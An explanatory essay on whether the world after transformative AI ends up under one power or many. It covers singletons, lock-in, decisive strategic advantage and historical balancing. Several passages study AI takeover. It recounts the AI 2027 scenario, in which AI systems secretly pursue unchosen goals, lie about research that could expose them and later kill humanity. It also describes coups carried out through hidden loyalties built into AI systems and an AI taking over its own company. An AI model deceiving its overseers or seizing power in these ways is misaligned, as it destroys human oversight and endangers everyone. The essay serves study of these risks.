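# After Advanced AI: One Ruler, Many Powers, and Whether History Settles

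## What it would mean for history to settle after advanced AI

Transformative AI is AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and so could change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about who would hold power if it were built. One actor, whether a state, a company or an AI system, might take control of everything. Many actors with different goals might go on competing and bargaining for a very long time. Or power might stay divided for a long time before a single world government takes over, perhaps one run by AI systems.

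Writers on the subject often conflate how many actors hold power with whether the arrangement keeps changing. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), uses Aristotle's scheme to classify AI futures by how many rule and for whose benefit. A single AI that respects human welfare is a monarchy, one that ignores it is a tyranny, and a handful of competing states or companies form an oligarchy. The classification does not consider how long any of these regimes would last. Other writers' labels do imply whether an arrangement will last, but not consistently. The forum essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists a "multipolar" world among its stable outcomes, and requires that no nation become dominant before the end of the century at the earliest. In Takahashi's multipolar scenario, from *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023),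 one power may still take over later.

### One power and many

*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The term comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

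Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. A singleton therefore requires neither a tyrant nor a machine. Some of his singletons have no central office. If every advanced culture came to accept the same values, those cultures together would count as one agency in his broad sense. A world under one moral code would also count if the code's followers favoured one another, giving everyone else a reason to join, and the code was detailed enough to coordinate its followers' actions.

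A singleton can contain many kinds of people with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does now. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve among themselves.

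A unified AI is a singleton that is either an AI or run by AI systems, whether it arose by conquest or merger. A multipolar period is a time after transformative AI when multiple actors hold power and none can overrule all the others.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage" for one way the world could go from many powers to one. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. How large a lead is needed depends on the circumstances. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Takahashi sets a much stricter test, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. Knowing that one has met this test is presumably even harder than meeting it.

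Whether anyone could get so far ahead depends a great deal on the balance between recursive self-improvement and technological diffusion. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each gain speeding up the next. Technological diffusion is the spread of a leader's inventions to rivals through trade, copying, leaks or theft.

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it to dominate others. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a nuclear-armed state builds superintelligence first and could dominate everyone, but instead uses the AI to give all humans a roughly equal say over the future. A singleton can also form without anyone having had a decisive strategic advantage, either by agreement or through the convergence of values that Bostrom describes.

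### Four combinations

In a steady state, the main facts about who holds power and for what ends no longer change much. A world with either one power or many could be in a steady state or not, so there are four combinations.

In the most familiar case, one power rules and history settles. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) imagines a global hegemon that writes a constitution, builds an AI whose goal is to enforce it, and gives that AI the means to do so. If the technology worked as he expects, the constitution could stay in force indefinitely.

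A single ruling power can also keep changing. A democratic world republic would be a singleton whose leaders and laws changed with its elections. MacAskill notes that even a world dictator might later cede power, or reflect extensively and come to want something else. A singleton can by definition prevent threats to its supremacy, but its policies can still change. It might also lose the ability to prevent those threats. Bostrom claims only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies develop in the right way.

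*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a fairly concrete account of how history could settle with many powers. The leading nations threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, which keeps them at a similar level of power, until they sign a treaty that AI systems enforce. Every party can verify that those systems comply, and the treaty ensures that no nation can ever take over a large fraction of the others. Defence dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than taking it, might have the same effect without a treaty. MacAskill argues that even fairly weak actors could then keep what they had, so the initial division of resources might persist.

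The world today has many powers and is still changing, and this could remain true after transformative AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, described such a future to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023). Groups of humans would still compete economically and militarily, but AI systems would run the companies and fight the wars on their behalf. A person might put money in an index fund and have little further involvement.

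How settled a world is depends on which facts one counts as the main ones. If an economy swung between boom and bust for a million years under the same owners and the same law, one could reasonably call that world settled or unsettled. Any settled world would also have to survive value drift, which is gradual, unchosen change in what an agent or society aims at. Experts disagree on the technical question of whether AI could hold values fixed. New inventions are another source of upheaval, but they would stop at technological maturity, the point at which nearly everything that can be invented has been invented.

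### Fukuyama's end of history

The idea that history might settle predates the debate about AI. As the Cold War was ending, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested in *The End of History?* (1989) that history as such was ending too. He meant that ideological evolution had reached its end point, and that Western liberal democracy would spread everywhere as "the final form of human government". He still expected enough events to fill the pages of the journal *Foreign Affairs*, so a war or a financial crisis would not refute his thesis. In *Have we reached the end of history?* (1989), published by the RAND Corporation, Fukuyama argued that liberalism had won primarily in the realm of ideas or consciousness, and he expected the ideal to govern the material world in the long run.

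In Fukuyama's end of history, many powers remain, but the form of government has settled. It stays settled because the idea behind it appeals to people. A country could still try another system, but Fukuyama predicts that no other system would win people over for good.

The AI version depends on the power to prevent change. Surveillance, automated armies and AI officials loyal to a fixed set of goals might keep an order in place even if nobody found it attractive, so the content of the order matters much less to whether it lasts. Fukuyama's argument supports only liberal democracy. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a wide variety of goals for millions of years, with examples ranging from democratic decision-making to reverence for a particular religion.

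The contrast is imperfect. Bostrom's singleton could form through a convergence of values, in which case it would rest on appeal, much as Fukuyama's liberal order does. MacAskill observes that rulers who could design new minds might design a population that sincerely endorsed the regime. The regime would then appeal to its people, but only because its rulers had the power to design them.

### Lock-in and path dependence

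The moment when the future becomes fixed is usually called "lock-in", but definitions of the term differ. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues reject this definition because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change, which is often hard to specify. Suppose the rulers are AI systems whose builders made them dislike a certain reform. The systems have every means of carrying it out but never will, so it is not at all clear whether the reform should be called possible.

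Their own definition is based on uncertainty rather than possibility. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and a much smaller set of outcomes has more than a trivial probability afterwards. Suppose ten constitutions each have a one-in-ten chance of governing the world in the distant future, and a war leaves two of them with 95 per cent of the probability between them. The war is a lock-in event by this definition, even though nobody can yet tell which of the two constitutions will prevail.

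Finnveden and colleagues have in mind the probabilities that a hypothetical, hyper-informed observer would assign. This observer has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random.

Lock-in of this kind does not need a ruler. One of the paper's examples is human extinction. In another, many independent groups send colonists into space in different directions, which makes global coordination permanently infeasible and so locks in plurality. The paper gives special attention to global value lock-in. After it, the values of everyone who holds power fall within a far narrower range than was once possible, and nobody with power is at all likely to adopt a value from outside that range. This definition has a drawback, which the paper acknowledges. It groups an individual who rashly imposes a first guess about the good society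 with a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it will probably not change its mind.

MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows of, but he prefers to speak of "persistent path-dependence". An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order and accidents of earlier events, which could have gone otherwise. MacAskill counts path dependence as persistent when its effects can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifespan, and he is interested in effects that predictably make the future better or worse. He objects to "lock-in" because the word suggests a state nobody can escape, whereas in some of the central cases the people in power could change society but don't. Defining a locked-in state as one that persists with high probability is difficult because the definition depends on what counts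 as persisting. A permissive reading includes cases that are plainly not lock-in, while a restrictive one excludes a society permanently confined to a narrow range of boom-and-bust cycles. MacAskill thinks the definition in terms of uncertainty makes lock-in a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary between the two, since nobody has said exactly how much uncertainty is "notable" or how big a reduction is "significant".

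His example is a contest between the US and China for global hegemony after someone has built aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people that pursues the goals its makers intended. If an American victory and a Chinese one lead to different ranges of futures, and the contest removes one of those ranges, then the contest strongly affects where things end up, even if the winner's system of government later changes dramatically. A visitor arriving centuries later might find almost nothing left of the winning regime and conclude that its victory had locked nothing in, but the visitor would be seeing only one of the possible histories. So a world can be locked in, in the sense Finnveden and colleagues give the term, long before it reaches a steady state.

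A world could also reach a steady state without any lock-in. If a particular final order was always going to arrive, its arrival removes no uncertainty. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that a world state is such an order. If he is right, founding one would lock in nothing about the number of powers, though it might well lock in whose laws the state enforced.

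### The main positions

Four views dominate the debate, and a person can consistently hold more than one of them.

The best-known defenders of the view that one actor will take all power early are Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Aschenbrenner for the claim that a lead of only months could be decisive. Christiano is a main holder of the view that many powers will persist for a long time. He told Patel that he expects a long stretch with "a bunch of states and a bunch of different economic powers". The view that many powers will eventually become one is held mainly by Wendt, who thinks the struggle of individuals and groups for recognition will lead to a world state, and by Bostrom, who thinks an eventual singleton more likely than not. Christiano also expects something like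 a strong world government in the very long run. The chief sceptic about any lasting settlement is the economist Robin Hanson. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he grants that competition may eventually make values converge, but doubts that immortal minds would have stable values. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for ages would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

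## The case that one actor takes all power early

The case for an early singleton has four steps. First, AI systems take over AI research. Second, the project that reaches this point first improves its systems too fast for rivals to catch up. Third, it turns that lead into power over economies, armies and governments. Fourth, it uses that power to stop anyone else from reaching the same point. Each step depends on the ones before it, so if each had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 24 per cent chance. Defenders disagree about how fast the second step has to be and what kind of actor would win.

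### AI takes over AI research

The first step needs AI that can do a research team's whole job, including choosing which experiments to run. Writing code faster than people is not enough. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives rough estimates of the difference. In March 2027 its fictional American company, OpenBrain, runs 200,000 copies of a coding system named Agent-3. Together they are estimated to match 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at thirty times human speed. Yet the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because other parts of the research slow the work and extra coding brings diminishing returns. The speedup reaches 25 times once AI outdoes the best human researchers, and 2,000 times with full superintelligence. All of these figures are guesses. In July 2025 Kokotajlo and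 his colleagues made their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that companies are trying to automate AI research before law or any other profession. Most people would therefore still be doing their jobs much as they do now when the companies' systems became superintelligent. If he is right, outsiders would see little of the leader's advantage as it developed. The leader would also begin the third step with very few robots and factories of its own.

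### The head start and the doubling time

For the second step to work, capability must double in much less time than the leader's head start. Suppose capability is measured by something countable, such as the amount of research a project's AI systems complete in a month, and the nearest rival begins the same growth *h* months after the leader. If capability doubles every *d* months, the leader is 2^(*h*/*d*) times as capable as the rival when the rival starts. A four-month head start therefore produces a 16-fold gap if capability doubles every month, but only about a 1.6-fold gap if it doubles every six months.

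After that the ratio stops growing. If both sides double at the same rate, a gap of 16-fold or 1.6-fold stays that size, and in four months the rival can do whatever the leader can do today. A leader that wants to exploit an ability nobody can yet counter has to act within those four months. If further improvements get harder to find as capability rises, the rival will also be catching up.

The ratio does keep growing if the doubling time keeps shrinking. At one doubling a week, four months contain about 17 doublings, and the gap passes 100,000-fold. MacAskill argues that capability would grow this way, faster than exponentially, in an intelligence explosion, the runaway form of recursive self-improvement, so even a small lead could soon become decisive. He expects one country or a coalition of allies "to become far more powerful than all others", even if the world keeps power from a very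 small group. Whether research would speed up in this way depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which economists have tried to model.

In the oldest version of the case, the leading project needs hardly any head start. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pictured capability doubling in seconds to hours, assuming that a machine mind would think at something like the clock speed of its processor. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if AI goes from human level to superintelligence in hours, days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to be making that transition at the same time, so the first one probably gains a decisive strategic advantage.

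Language models are much slower than that, and building a better one has usually required a long training run. If a run takes three to six months, a leader with a four-month head start can finish at most one before its rival reaches the same starting point. Engineers could make improvements much faster by changing the software around a model without retraining it, but nobody knows how much those changes would improve the model's abilities.

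### Innovation from many sources

Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's picture in their "AI-Foom" debate, which ran on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and continued on stage in June 2011. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, explosive takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky expected a very fast change, while Hanson expected AI to arrive as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Each technology would be a base for the next, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

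Hanson's picture gives a strong objection to the second step. If innovations come from everywhere, every project depends mostly on what others have found, and no project gets far ahead. It seems that a project would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined in order to overpower it.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could gain a decisive lead even if takeoff is gradual. He borrowed Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. For example, he gave the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910 with all its forces, roughly a 90 per cent chance of beating everyone else. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of four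 months to three years should be enough in a world moving 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance of a single project gaining such a lead at 30 per cent or more.

He also argued that such a project need not out-invent everyone else. Suppose ten projects each make ten discoveries a year, and nine of them publish everything while the tenth publishes nothing. The secretive project can use 100 new discoveries a year, while each of the others can use only 90. After three years it is 30 discoveries ahead, although it has made only a tenth of the world's discoveries. England tried something similar during the Industrial Revolution when it passed laws to keep its machinery from spreading abroad, but it failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo thought one company could keep secrets better than a whole economy, particularly if it had to keep them for only a few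 years.

Within months, Kokotajlo found a flaw in his own argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he wrote, "My original argument was wrong", because it had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example, 30 secret discoveries are worth four months when the other projects gain 90 a year. If the whole world speeds up tenfold, the other projects gain 900 a year, and the same 30 discoveries are worth about twelve days. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway slip road three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart at the top. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which represents most new ideas being public, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

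So Hanson's objection survives the first reply, at least if the leader does a small share of the inventing. The stronger reply is that AI could increase that share. Human inventors live all over the world and no company can hire them all, but AI researchers would be copies of a program, and most would run wherever the best program and the most computing power were. Kokotajlo guesses in his review that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody has shown that 30 per cent is the right threshold. But the disagreement with Hanson then depends on how much of the world's AI research happens inside one project and how much of it leaks, which can be measured.

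### From a lead in AI to power over states

The third step requires a way to turn better AI into control of people and territory before the window closes. Aschenbrenner gives the most confident account in *Situational Awareness* (2024), using the 1991 Gulf War as a comparison. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology twenty to thirty years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He claims that a lead of only months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast.

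Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner claims that the advantage would hold even against states that have them. He argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of small drones could sabotage the weapons before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent, to show how good missile defence already is. The same success rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let three through. Preventing retaliation would take a far better defence, and the attacker would have to trust it without having tested it against a real nuclear strike. Aschenbrenner may be right that superintelligence could supply such a defence, but the Gulf War gives little reason to think so.

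A short lead may also leave too little time to build up industry. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that superintelligent managers might convert car factories and build robots about five times as fast as the United States retooled for the Second World War. He reasoned that the best industrialists are already much faster than ordinary managers, so human performance is probably nowhere near the limit. In *AI 2027*, the conversion takes a year even at that speed. A rival four months behind would have its own superintelligence long before the leader's factories were finished. The leader would have to slow the rival down or win by some means that needs little industry, such as hacking good enough to shut down an enemy's armed forces, which Aschenbrenner suggests.

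Defeating an army is also easier than ruling a country. Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis in 2025, points out that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, though it was the stronger side in each. Iraq supports both sides of the argument, because its army collapsed in 100 hours but Americans later occupied the country for years without getting the result they wanted. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have only stone-age tools but have driven off every attempt at contact.

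These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Outsiders leave the people of North Sentinel alone mainly because they have little to gain from the island and are unwilling to kill its inhabitants. Mateusz is considering a state that wants to spread its values by morally acceptable means, and says that the example may not apply to other motives. A ruthless state, or an AI indifferent to human life, would have no such moral limit. Occupations also fail partly because the occupier's voters and soldiers tire of them, and robots would not tire.

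One actor might take all power without occupying other countries. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) describe how the first project to build transformative AI could become a world government without intending to. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed, block rival projects and claim the resources of space. It could then decide whether anyone else had a say. MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative and list other possibilities, including one in which bottlenecks slow the leader and competitors soon catch up. They also think a private company is less likely than a state to get this far, because its own government starts with far more force and can take the company over once it sees what is happening. A leading state answers to no higher government, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts that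 chip factories need, until it shared its AI. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to pressure.

### How *AI 2027* gets there without a war

In *AI 2027*, the winner gets past the leading state's armed forces because the state invites it in. OpenBrain automates its research early in 2027. In February, Chinese spies steal the weights of its model Agent-2, the learned numbers that make it work. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do no serious damage. Over the following months, OpenBrain's models grow more capable and begin secretly pursuing goals that nobody chose. Researchers then discover that the AI has been lying about the results of research that could have exposed it. The news leaks, and the company and the government must decide whether to go back to a weaker model with China only a few months behind.

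The story has two endings. In one, the race continues. The AI cites China as a reason to use it ever more widely, and officials who were already inclined to do so deploy it throughout the government and the armed forces. It helps the United States build robots quickly. Once there are enough of them, it kills all humans with a biological weapon and colonises space. In the other ending, the United States merges its leading projects, brings in outside researchers and returns to systems whose written reasoning people can read. The merged project builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee makes a deal with China's weaker AI and uses its power in ways that are largely good for the world.

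The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence that events will go this way. But it does show why a takeover may not require a decisive strategic advantage in the military sense. In the first ending, the AI never has to defeat the American armed forces because they have already adopted it. The size of the lead also has little effect on the outcome for everyone else in the story. China is a few months behind at the fork in both versions, and whether the result is extinction or prosperity depends on the leading AI's loyalty and on whether the committee happens to be decent.

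The group behind the scenario now wants to prevent the race. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on its follow-up plan, in which the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown and develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. With longer doubling times, a lead of a few months would also be worth much less.

### Ruling without officials

The fourth step requires the means to detect and stop other projects for as long as anyone might start one. Kokotajlo imagines a benign version, in which the leading project helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI development. Whatever the purpose, someone has to do the monitoring and enforcement across the whole planet, and past empires had trouble with both.

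An emperor cannot collect taxes in every province or command every army in person. He has to appoint governors and generals, who have aims of their own. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, because the ruler (the principal) cannot fully see or control what his agents do on his behalf. A general with enough troops to hold a distant frontier also has enough to march on the capital. In AD 69 the Roman legions on the Rhine made their commander Vitellius emperor, and within the year the eastern legions had helped replace him with their own commander, Vespasian. A ruler can divide commands, rotate governors and set spies on both, but each precaution makes the empire slower and weaker, and he cannot fully control the spies either. His dependence on soldiers and officials also protects everyone else, since they might refuse an order and he can do little without them.

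AI could remove this limit. A ruler who could reliably set the goals of AI systems could use them to staff an army, a police force and a tax office. Copies of one system could share information far faster than officials can write reports, and would not compete to succeed the ruler. Aschenbrenner warns that robot soldiers and police programmed for perfect obedience would end the risk of coups and popular revolts. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his own mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans".

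All of this assumes that the ruler's AI systems are loyal. If they are not, the ruler faces a worse version of the old problem of disloyal subordinates. An emperor could play ambitious generals off against one another because they distrusted each other, but a million copies of one system might all share the same hidden aim. Kokotajlo observes that if a handful of companies each run a few models in a million copies, about ten minds would decide almost everything. The single actor at the end of the four steps might then be the AI, as in the first ending of *AI 2027*, rather than the humans who thought they had won.

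No longer depending on other people also makes it easier to seize a state from within, a danger Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants, a small group that controlled those systems, openly or through hidden loyalties built into them, could take power without that cooperation. A head of government or the leaders of an AI company might do this.

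This gives a company a way to take power without fighting its own government. In Kokotajlo's review, the company he worries about takes over the American state through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery, probably after its own AI systems have taken over the company. The company then gains the state's weapons and its lead over other countries. Small groups have often gained control of large organisations, so the company's strength relative to the people who supervise it may matter much more than its strength relative to the army.

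MacAskill and Hadshar would guard against this by putting the first project under several democratic governments at once. In a model they describe as very simplified, any one leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders all had to go along with the attempt, the chance would be 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16 per cent. This calculation assumes that the leaders' decisions are independent. A crisis that frightened all of them, or one AI system advising all of them, could push them the same way, and the chance would then be much closer to 20 per cent.

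## The case that many powers persist for a long time

People who expect many powers to last can accept that AI will take over AI research and that one project will reach that point first. They doubt that the project's lead would last long enough for it to disarm everyone else. They also expect the weaker powers to combine against the strongest once several have advanced AI, so a leader that misses its first chance at domination may never get another.

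Christiano both expects and hopes for such a world. He told Patel that people naturally want several generations to decide what should come after them, while companies could build very capable AI within a few years. He would like AI to arrive in a form that people can use before they redesign world government or hand the future to machines. He admits that a world with a lot of war is not the best imaginable, only the most desirable of those he thinks achievable. The grounds for expecting such a world concern how fast AI improves and how rivals behave, since wanting it does not make it more likely.

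### Why a leader might not get away

The leader's advantage shrinks if improvements get harder to find. Suppose a project's first doubling of capability takes one month, and each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With a four-month head start, the project is about five times as capable as its rival on the day the rival starts. Eleven months later, the project is still four months ahead but only about a third more capable.

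Language models show diminishing returns of roughly this kind as long as developers keep to one method. Each time developers want to cut a model's prediction error by the same fraction, they have to multiply the computing power again. But a new method can reset these returns, and AI researchers would spend much of their time looking for new methods. Christiano told Patel that everything depends on whether each doubling of research effort improves the software enough to double the output of the AI researchers again. In 2023 he put the chance that software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion at about 50 per cent. He suspected that the returns to research look better in the historical record than they are, because developers were also getting ever larger computers. A project with a fixed stock of chips would run out of easy gains sooner.

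If better software is not enough, the leader needs more chips and electricity. Christiano expects new chip factories and very large data centres to take years to build, and he thinks there may be a period when AI still needs human workers. That period would also slow the leader down, as would training runs that last months. These delays would give rivals time to notice what was happening and buy chips of their own.

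In a close race, the leader's rivals are nearly as well equipped as the leader and can use their own AI to guard their computers. Buying up the world's chips or winning political influence would probably take longer than the lead lasts, so the leader's best hope might be to break into those computers and corrupt or delete the rivals' models. This is a weak point in the case for plurality. Nobody knows whether the best AI could get through defences built by slightly weaker AI, but if it could, the leader might be able to end the race in one night, because there may be only three or four serious rivals. The more widely advanced AI has spread, the more targets the leader would have to attack at once.

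### A few large AIs, or a vast population of them

A world of many powers could take two forms. It might have a handful of very large AI systems, each perhaps attached to a state or a company, that watch one another closely and make and break alliances. Game theory suits this case because each system's choices affect all the others. Or it might have millions or billions of AI systems with many owners and goals, where hardly any single system affects the whole. Economics and evolutionary theory describe that world better because each system can do little to change the prices, laws and competitors it faces.

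A handful of powers could become one through a single war or merger. A vast population would be harder to conquer, but someone would have to stop individual members from doing enormous damage. If defence is about as easy as attack, the law-abiding majority could contain a rogue system much as societies now contain criminals. Where attack is easier, Christiano would restrict the means of attack. He told Patel that people may become rich enough to own factories that could make tanks, so the law would have to forbid that, as well as asking an AI how to murder a million people. He thinks states would ultimately need international agreements on technologies useful in both war and terrorism. He does not expect such rules to work forever, but he thinks they might work for a very long time.

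Kokotajlo's point about copies applies here too, since a billion agents running on three companies' models might amount to only three powers.

### How weaker powers hold back a stronger one

When one state grows strong enough to threaten the others, they can build up their own forces or join together against it. Political scientists call this balancing. In the best-known theory of it, Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), states balance because no authority stands above them, so each has to protect itself and watch for rivals that might subdue it. This caution tends to make bids for domination fail, whether or not anyone set out to preserve a balance.

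Suppose four AI powers hold 35, 25, 20 and 20 per cent of the world's strength, and the stronger side wins any war. The leader would beat any one of the others but lose to all three together, by 65 to 35. Any two of them would be enough, since even the two smallest have 40 between them. Duck of Minerva's *Balancing and the balance of power, part 1* (2005), a post on an international relations blog, gives a similar illustration with four states, and adds that if a different state later becomes the strongest, the alliance should re-form against that one. The post also quotes the Renaissance historian Francesco Guicciardini on the alliance of Naples, Milan and Florence against Venice, which was stronger than any single member but "much weaker than all of them together".

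The alliance in the example can survive if one member stands aside, because the other two still outweigh the leader, but it fails if two do. Each member would rather let the others fight the war, which economists call free-riding, so two might well stand aside.

Bribery is more dangerous than free-riding. If the leader gets one of the powers with 20 per cent to join it, its side has 55 and the other side has 45. The leader therefore needs to win over only one rival, perhaps by promising it some of another's territory. Once they have won, the leader can turn on its partner. A far-sighted power would refuse the offer, but it might fear that one of the others would accept first. In Machiavelli's account, the Venetians made a bad bargain of this kind when they brought King Louis of France into Italy to gain a couple of districts, and made him master of a third of the country.

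Secrecy and speed can defeat even a loyal alliance. If the leader doubles its strength without anyone noticing, it has 70 against the others' 65. Even if the others could see it growing, a leader that doubled its strength every year while they grew by half would pass all three combined in a little over two years. If everything happened ten times faster, they would have about eleven weeks to agree on what to do.

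### Balancing in world history

Waltz drew his theory from Europe, where every attempt at lasting domination failed, but he believed it held in every century. Nine scholars tested that belief in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), and a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). European evidence could not confirm that a theory built to explain Europe was universal, so the book's eight case studies come from elsewhere or from earlier times, including the Assyrian empire, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas before 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

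Kaufman and colleagues looked first at outcomes. If the theory is right, power should usually have been divided between two or more leading states. They also looked at behaviour, in case states tried to balance but something else overwhelmed their efforts. They counted an alliance as balancing only if it aimed to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. If a state sided with the would-be hegemon against a neighbour, they counted that as helping the hegemon, whatever the state's reasons.

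In the eight cases, one state repeatedly came to dominate. The book's wider survey covers more than forty systems of states over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), the survey found that balanced and unbalanced systems were about equally common, and that Europe was exceptional in never having fallen under one power.

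Kaufman and colleagues explain how balancing can fail. States may leave it to others, or be unable to tell which of several ambitious neighbours is the most dangerous. An alliance against the old hegemon may clear the way for a new hegemon. Reforms that would strengthen a threatened state often hurt powerful people inside it, who resist them.

In China, states balanced against would-be conquerors with some success for centuries, but they failed to stop Qin from unifying the country in 221 BC. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui dates the Chinese system of states from 656 BC. For more than three centuries, one state after another tried to dominate the rest, and each failed because rivals combined against it or because it tried to conquer too much. Then, from 356 BC, the western state of Qin introduced reforms. It conscripted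 its men, taxed almost everything above subsistence, chose officials on merit and extended its administration down to individual households. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers before the reforms and 51 of the 95 after them.

The other states answered those 51 wars with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat it without stopping its rise. Meanwhile, its six rivals attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars. In 312 BC Qin faced an alliance of Chu and Qi, each stronger than Qin. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six. Chu attacked in a rage, lost badly and ended up with less land than before. Qi did not intervene. In 247 BC a general from Wei led an allied army to victory over Qin. Qin then bribed officials at Wei's court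 to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance broke up. Hui finds no effective alliance against Qin after that.

Europe had ambitious rulers too, but Hui suggests that many of them weakened their own states by hiring mercenaries, taking unsustainable loans and selling public offices. If so, Europe's balance lasted partly because its would-be conquerors organised conquest badly. Kaufman and colleagues observe that when rulers find better ways to govern, empires can grow quickly and change a whole system of states. AI officials and soldiers could be the biggest such improvement in history. Powers outside the old core, notably Russia and the United States, also helped to keep Europe's balance. Once AI has spread across the Earth, no such outsiders will be left, though a new AI project might have the same effect.

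Still, these findings are weaker evidence against plurality than they seem. A hegemon in this research only has to dominate most of a system, whereas a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy. Rome counts as a hegemon even though it had the Parthian empire on its border. China stood above Korea, Vietnam and Japan for centuries and mostly left them to govern themselves. Hegemony also doesn't always last. Oxford University Press's claim that China never again became a struggle between several states after 221 BC is too strong. China broke up after the Han dynasty fell in AD 220 and was divided for most of the next three and a half centuries.

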